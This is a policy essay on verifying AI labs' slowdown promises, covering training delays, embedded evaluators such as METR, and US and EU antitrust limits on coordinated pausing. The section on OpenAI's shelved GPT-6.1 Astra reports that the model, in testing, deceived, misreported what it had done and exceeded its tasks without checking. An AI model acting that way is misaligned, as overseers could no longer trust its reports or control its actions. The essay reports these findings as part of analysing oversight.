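A training run leaves little trace outside the company. If it used a tenth of a developer's chips, and those chips would otherwise have been serving customers, the developer's electricity use would hardly change. Rivals therefore depend on people for information about runs. Someone who left Anthropic for a competitor in October might have known that pretraining was due to start in November, but that information would soon have been out of date, and confidentiality agreements limit what former employees may share. Once a model is on sale, rivals can test its abilities and guess its size from its price and speed. But by then the run is over, and rivals can mistake the effect of better training methods for that of a larger run.

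Internal use can stay hidden for longer. METR learned of three internal models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released when METR published its findings on 5 November. The public heard of the oldest one three or four months after its training ended, and only because Anthropic had given METR access. Accidents can also reveal an internal model, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, but they are more likely to expose a careless developer than a careful one that is breaking its word.

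Companies publish a lot about their safety work, but outsiders can't easily tell how much effort went into it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and development, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose problems included its sample size. Commenting on Amodei's November essay, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

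A promise not to release a model before a given date is the easiest for outsiders to check, since rivals would learn of a breach within hours and could hardly mistake it. A promise not to build or rent more computing capacity is the next easiest, although a company could hide a contract inside a supplier's totals. Outsiders can check promises about training, internal use and safety work only with information from somebody inside the company. METR's finding implies that a developer could keep its promises on releases and computing capacity and still speed up by using unreleased models to improve its methods.

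### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. According to WPXI, he said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and the company would extend the delay if its progress on safety was not good enough by January.

In its securities filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay. According to Tech Trenches, the company wrote that it had recently chosen to put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. The essay is consistent with the filing, but it also named the months of the original and new start dates and gave better alignment as another reason.

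A false statement in the filing would be riskier than one in the essay. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over an important misstatement in its registration statement, the document it must file before the sale. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they show that they checked with reasonable care, so they too had a reason to ask whether the delay was real. Someone who sued over the essay would generally have to prove that Amodei knew his claim was false or was reckless about it.

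However, this law protects shareholders better than it protects rivals. Investors can generally recover only losses that the misstatement caused, and a company that had secretly trained its model on schedule would be further ahead than they thought. Its shares might even rise when the truth came out, unless investors had paid extra for its reputation for safety. The law therefore deters companies from hiding a delay more than from falsely claiming one.

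Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. This is better evidence that the delay was real, because a company that wanted to impress people with its restraint would probably have announced it more prominently, as Anthropic did a month later. But companies preparing to sell shares have a reason to list every risk they can think of, because a warning protects them if things go wrong.

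Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay could use up half of it. But the company can keep improving its existing models and training methods while it waits, so the next model may arrive less than six weeks late. The share price is weak evidence of how much the delay hurts the company. It rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but investors had known about the delay for a month, and Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

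Anthropic says it has made a larger sacrifice before. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead. This delay was easier to confirm than the one in pretraining because customers could see that the model wasn't for sale, but Anthropic could still use it internally.

Anthropic's staff, and outsiders with enough access to its systems, could confirm whether pretraining had started. A rival could respond by delaying its own next run for six weeks, but it would have the same difficulty proving the delay.

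### The 14-day rule

Anthropic's rule against using a new frontier model for capabilities research in its first 14 days delays that research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20 per cent faster, they would do in those 14 days what would have taken about 11.7 days with it, so they would lose 2.3 days. If it would double their speed, they would lose seven days.

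Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. On the same assumptions, that wait would set a developer back 10 to 15 days per new model if the model made research 20 per cent faster, and 30 to 45 days if it made research twice as fast. Self-reports suggest that the gain from a new model can be large. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But such reports are hard to interpret, and people who do their own tasks twice as fast don't necessarily make the whole company's research twice as fast.

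An evaluator could check compliance with the rule from records of which jobs used the new model. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei doesn't promise in his essay that anyone will keep or publish these records. Rivals could adopt a similar rule without giving up much, so adopting one is weak evidence of sincerity.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in testing. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking first.

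Outsiders could see that the model did not appear in October, but the explanation came from OpenAI. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the newspaper did not say which ones. The explanation is plausible, but a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too.

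OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales of a model it had meant to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The loss was probably modest. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. It also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale by November. Rivals couldn't easily do the same, because OpenAI had reacted to a fault in one model, and a competitor whose model passed the same tests would have had nothing to hold back.

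Two of OpenAI's other measures may have slowed the company more, but were harder to see. In September it said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools. Its new monitoring has also shifted some computing power towards safety. Both measures can slow the development of later models as well as the current one. Rivals could copy them, but only people with access to OpenAI's internal records could confirm that the company had carried them out.

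### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outsiders access, on different terms. As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

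On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

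UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A rival would need that compute and training information to judge whether Anthropic had slowed down, so the evaluators would have to judge on the rival's behalf.

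In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell is probably right about a full audit, but checking an assurance of restraint may require answering a much narrower question, such as whether any pretraining run above a certain size began before 1 January. Six people with access to the right records could answer that. METR could apparently publish the answer too, since a start date doesn't appear to fall within the categories that Anthropic has said it may redact.

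OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that their access fell well short of what Altman had promised. The projects are short pilots without access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom the evaluators can talk to. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

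None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the check that matters most for an assurance. METR now works with both companies and could in principle compare them. But Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded in one company from working in another at the same time.

### What METR's assessment could establish

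METR's November assessment is the best test so far of what deep access can reveal about a developer's speed. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, was separate from the embedded evaluation, and gave Anthropic more freedom to redact. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw internal test scores and data on computing power, interviewed about 15 key employees and submitted a report of about 100 pages. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

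METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

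Rivals deciding whether to trust an assurance need METR's verdict more than Anthropic's training methods, so the redactions matter less to those that trust METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. That access gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with the companies. After METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face incident, they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced their judgement calls in writing and redacting the report, but they stood by their findings.

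Even a trusted evaluator may be unable to measure a modest slowdown. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had promised to slow down by a fifth and done so, the rate would have fallen to about 1.5 times the old one. That is still within the interval, so a similar assessment might not have shown whether the company had kept its promise. A promise to halve its speed would have been much easier to check. Evaluators might detect smaller changes by repeating the same measurements, but they would need many months of data.

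METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it privately believed. In August, the company's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's public wording may have been true, but a rival that relied on it could have underestimated how fast the company was moving.

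### Whether partial observation is enough

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that trust is too low for a halt without formal verification. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and to approve and monitor those above 10²². Governments would find the chips needed for such training by tracking supply chains and power use, gathering intelligence, inspecting suspicious sites and listening to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

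Their argument is strongest for the halt they have in mind, which would involve hostile governments and might last for decades, because a single successful cheat could defeat its purpose. Formal verification has limits too. The speed-up at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, and Scher and colleagues accept that better methods could make their proposal less effective. They would therefore restrict research as well as training, and verify those restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. For research, their formal verification would be much like what embedded evaluators and former employees can already offer.

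Companies that trust each other somewhat may need less evidence. In the stag hunt described earlier, a developer holds back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose that each piece of evidence, such as a missing release or a cancelled contract for computing power, is twice as likely if the rival is holding back as if it is racing. A developer that starts at even odds needs only one piece of evidence to reach two-thirds. One that starts at 20 per cent needs three, and one that starts at 5 per cent needs six. These counts assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. Often they aren't, because several news reports may all come from the same company announcement.

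Partial observation can also deter cheating, since a patient developer may keep its word if it sees even an 11 per cent chance of exposure in each period. It can also rule out some of the worst things a developer might fear about a rival. If the developer knows roughly how much computing power the rival has, it can be confident that the rival isn't secretly training a model that would need ten times as much. That may be enough to stop the developer from racing as a precaution.

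A developer would gain relatively little by cheating on the modest slowdown that Amodei favours, but this kind of slowdown is also the hardest to observe. A complete halt to large training runs would be easier to check, because a single run would break it, but a developer that cheated would gain much more.

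## Competition law and agreements to slow down

A non-binding assurance can still be an illegal agreement, because competition law doesn't require a contract or a signature. Developers could make a promised slowdown easier to check by naming a date, setting a limit on computing power and comparing records, but each of those steps would also help a plaintiff prove that they had formed an illegal agreement.

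### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels since 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. The law firm Holland & Knight, which has analysed pacing agreements, explains that the Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff therefore has to show that companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

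Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning that judges condemn them without considering their effects. These include agreements to fix prices or to limit output solely to reduce competition. Judges assess most other restraints under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice between these standards to decide any case about pacing AI development. A bare agreement to slow down together could be treated as illegal per se, and a safety justification would then probably not save it. A joint safety project whose members each set their own timetable is much more likely to be assessed under the rule of reason.

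A good motive is a weak defence for an agreement that restrains competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court ruled that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants had jointly refused new cases until their fees went up. The court accepted that the old fees might have been too low but still found the boycott illegal per se.

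An agreement between competitors to slow innovation can be as unlawful as one to raise prices. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting it. AI developers would have a better reason for an agreement, because they would be delaying a dangerous technology instead of a protective one. But in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for restricting competition, so developers would need to make that argument to Congress rather than a court.

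### From independent decisions to agreements

A company that decides on its own to slow down does not break competition law. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer acting alone may choose whom it sells to and announce its terms in advance. Anthropic's unilateral six-week training delay looks like this kind of decision.

Competition law also allows companies to watch each other and act alike. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), several film distributors had each refused to give a suburban cinema new films, and the court held that parallel conduct doesn't by itself prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it added that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. If OpenAI read about Anthropic's delay and postponed a run of its own, that alone would not be enough to plead or prove an agreement.

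Judges look for further evidence of an agreement, known as plus factors. One is conduct that would make no business sense for a company unless its rivals did the same. Restraint in a stag hunt fits this description, because it benefits a developer only if its rivals also hold back. A developer therefore faces the least legal risk if it slows down for a reason that would hold whatever its rivals did, such as a model failing its tests.

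Public signalling is harder to classify. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, told stock market analysts that the company would stop a price war if its only rival did too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude. It used the FTC Act because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and the rival had not accepted. Airline passengers later sued four carriers whose executives had publicly praised "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in adding seats. Two carriers settled for a total of $60 million, and in 2023 a judge refused to dismiss the claims against the other two before trial.

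Two rulings from September 2026 show what judges look for when deciding whether to dismiss a price-fixing case early. In Illinois, a judge let a case against cardboard makers continue because repeated price rises soon after public announcements were enough to suggest an agreement (A&O Shearman, *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action*, 2026). Two days earlier, a judge in New York had dismissed claims against makers of concrete additives because the buyers pointed to neither direct evidence of an American conspiracy nor parallel conduct by the American companies (A&O Shearman, *Southern District Of New York Dismisses Price-Fixing Claims*, 2026).

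An actual agreement can be very informal. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose certain terms on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had discussed the letter with one another, because each had joined the plan knowing that it needed all of them.

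A joint statement makes a plaintiff's task even easier. In August 2026 a Massachusetts judge let students sue 32 universities over an alleged agreement not to compete for applicants admitted early. According to The National Law Review's *Federal Court Allows Antitrust Class Action Challenging Early Decision Practices to Proceed*, the judge treated a joint statement as direct evidence of an agreement and did not dismiss universities that had behaved similarly without joining the statement. The students still have to prove their claims.

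### Why a more useful promise is riskier

Making an assurance more specific and more clearly mutual makes it more useful to a rival, but also makes it look more like an agreement.

| What developer A might say | Value to developer B | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| "AI development should slow down" | Very little | Low |
| "We will start our next training run in March" | Some, if B can check | Low, if A decided alone |
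| "We will wait until March if B does" | More, because B learns what its own restraint would achieve | Higher; this resembles the Valassis offer |
| "A and B will both wait until March" | High | High; competitors have agreed to limit output |
| The same, with shared records and a penalty for cheating | Highest | Highest; the records also prove the agreement |

Lasting cartels relied on the practices in the last row of the table. If developers adopted them privately to avoid attention, they would lose the public pressure that helps them keep their promises, and the secrecy would look bad in court.

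A developer that never meant to slow down can also use the law as an excuse. It can say that its lawyers forbid it to promise more, and rivals can't tell this from honest caution. The best way around the problem is the approach in the second row, where a developer announces a precise date without conditions and its rivals then make their own decisions. But a long series of matching announcements would start to resemble the cardboard case.

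### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for northern California (Buist v. Anthropic). They want to represent subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

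The plaintiffs say that the companies made most of the agreement in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that they trace its beginnings to the employees' July statement. They argue that rivals may not decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

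The exchange on 12 September partly resembles the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. Amodei proposed a common plan to named competitors, all of them could see who else was reading, and three endorsed it within hours. But the film distributors also changed their terms, whereas no AI company said how much it would slow down, and agreeing that everyone should slow down is different from agreeing to do it. The plaintiffs will also struggle to show parallel slowdowns, given the frontier models released that autumn.

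The plaintiffs allege that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. Four days after they sued, a federal judge dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had conspired to suppress renewable energy, holding that less innovation isn't an antitrust injury without higher prices or lower output, according to Mondaq's *Michigan's Novel Antitrust Climate Suit Against Energy Companies Dismissed*. That ruling is unhelpful to the subscribers, but it doesn't bind a court in California, and they could reply that paying the same price for a worse model is an overcharge. Drivers have an easier argument in a New Mexico case about an alleged conspiracy to slow shale oil production, because less oil means higher petrol prices. A judge has allowed most of that case to continue, according to Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*.

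A successful plaintiff receives three times the loss, and any one defendant may have to pay the full award. Suppose that ten million subscribers paid $20 a month, and that a slowdown made six months of service worth 5 per cent less. They would have lost $60 million, so the award would be $180 million. Anthropic pays SpaceX that much for a little over four days of computing power. Damages on that scale would do little to deter these companies, but a court order forbidding coordination might, and so might the criminal penalties, which for individuals can reach ten years in prison.

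The case is still at an early stage. No court had certified the class by 3 October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling doesn't decide whether there was an agreement.

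If the lawsuit against slowing down continues, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' training schedules from before and after 12 September. Outsiders have lacked this evidence, so the case might establish for the first time whether any company slowed down, although the judge could keep the documents confidential.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

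"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In business, a moat is whatever protects an established company from new competitors. In remarks on 15 September that he described as his personal opinion, Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

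Congress was not much more receptive. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption for the most powerful companies in history. But Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The idea therefore had some support before the September essay made it controversial.

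Others think an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked. Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

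Much of this argument is about two different activities, discussing safety and agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Kanter, Altman and Lehane are probably right that existing law allows companies to discuss safety. None of them showed that competitors could lawfully agree on the pace of development, which is the part of Amodei's plan that most needs an exemption.

### What developers can do under existing law

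An article on Mondaq treats sharing technical information as carrying less antitrust risk. Developers can tell each other about vulnerabilities, incidents, malicious users and defensive techniques, much as companies have shared information about cyber threats under a 2014 policy statement from the FTC and the Justice Department. Discussing release dates, training budgets, capabilities or the pace of innovation is riskier. Hosting evaluators is less risky than either kind of exchange, because a company can do it without coordinating with competitors.

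Several statutes and doctrines offer some protection, but each has limits:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason, and reduces triple damages to single damages if the members notify the government. It generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, which a pacing agreement would do.
- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the sharing of cyber threat information. Congress gave it an expiry date and has had to extend it.
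- Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The administration would have to want such an agreement and supervise it.
- Since a 1961 Supreme Court case about railways, companies have been largely free to lobby together, even for laws that would restrict competition.

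Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter might influence a judge, but it doesn't stop subscribers or state governments from suing. There is little general guidance because in December 2024 the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

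Encouragement from officials doesn't by itself exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that officials had known of their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. President Trump's backing doesn't exempt the White House Accord either, though an accord about safeguards is less exposed to antitrust challenges than an agreement to slow development.

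European Union law restricts such agreements much as American law does. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty covers looser coordination as well as agreements, and expressly mentions limits on technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The treaty does allow agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm, if consumers get a fair share of the benefits and the restriction is indispensable. This exception gives developers a clearer legal basis for agreeing to slow down than American law does, but its conditions are hard to meet. In 2013 the Dutch competition authority objected to power companies' joint plan to close five old coal plants, because it expected the cleaner air to be worth less than the increase in electricity prices.

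### From voluntary pausing to a legal duty

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. If the scheme had applied to the deception that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic and Google might also have had to pause similar work.

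Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing and name competition law as a particular obstacle. The legal risk doesn't rise steadily from the loosest version to the strictest.

| Version | Why developers would pause | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low if each decides alone; higher if a rival's notice regularly triggers a pause |
| Pausing agreement | They have promised each other | High |
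| Shared auditor | They have agreed to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests | Still high, though rivals see less of each other's confidential information |
| Legal requirement | The law obliges them | Very low, because obeying a law isn't an agreement |

The middle two would do most to make private assurances dependable, but they are also the hardest to defend in court. A shared auditor can keep each developer's information confidential, but the developers would still have agreed on when to stop. A legal requirement avoids that problem and could be fairly narrow. For example, developers might have to report a failed test to a regulator, which would decide whether the others should pause. Competitors would then never have to negotiate the pace with each other.
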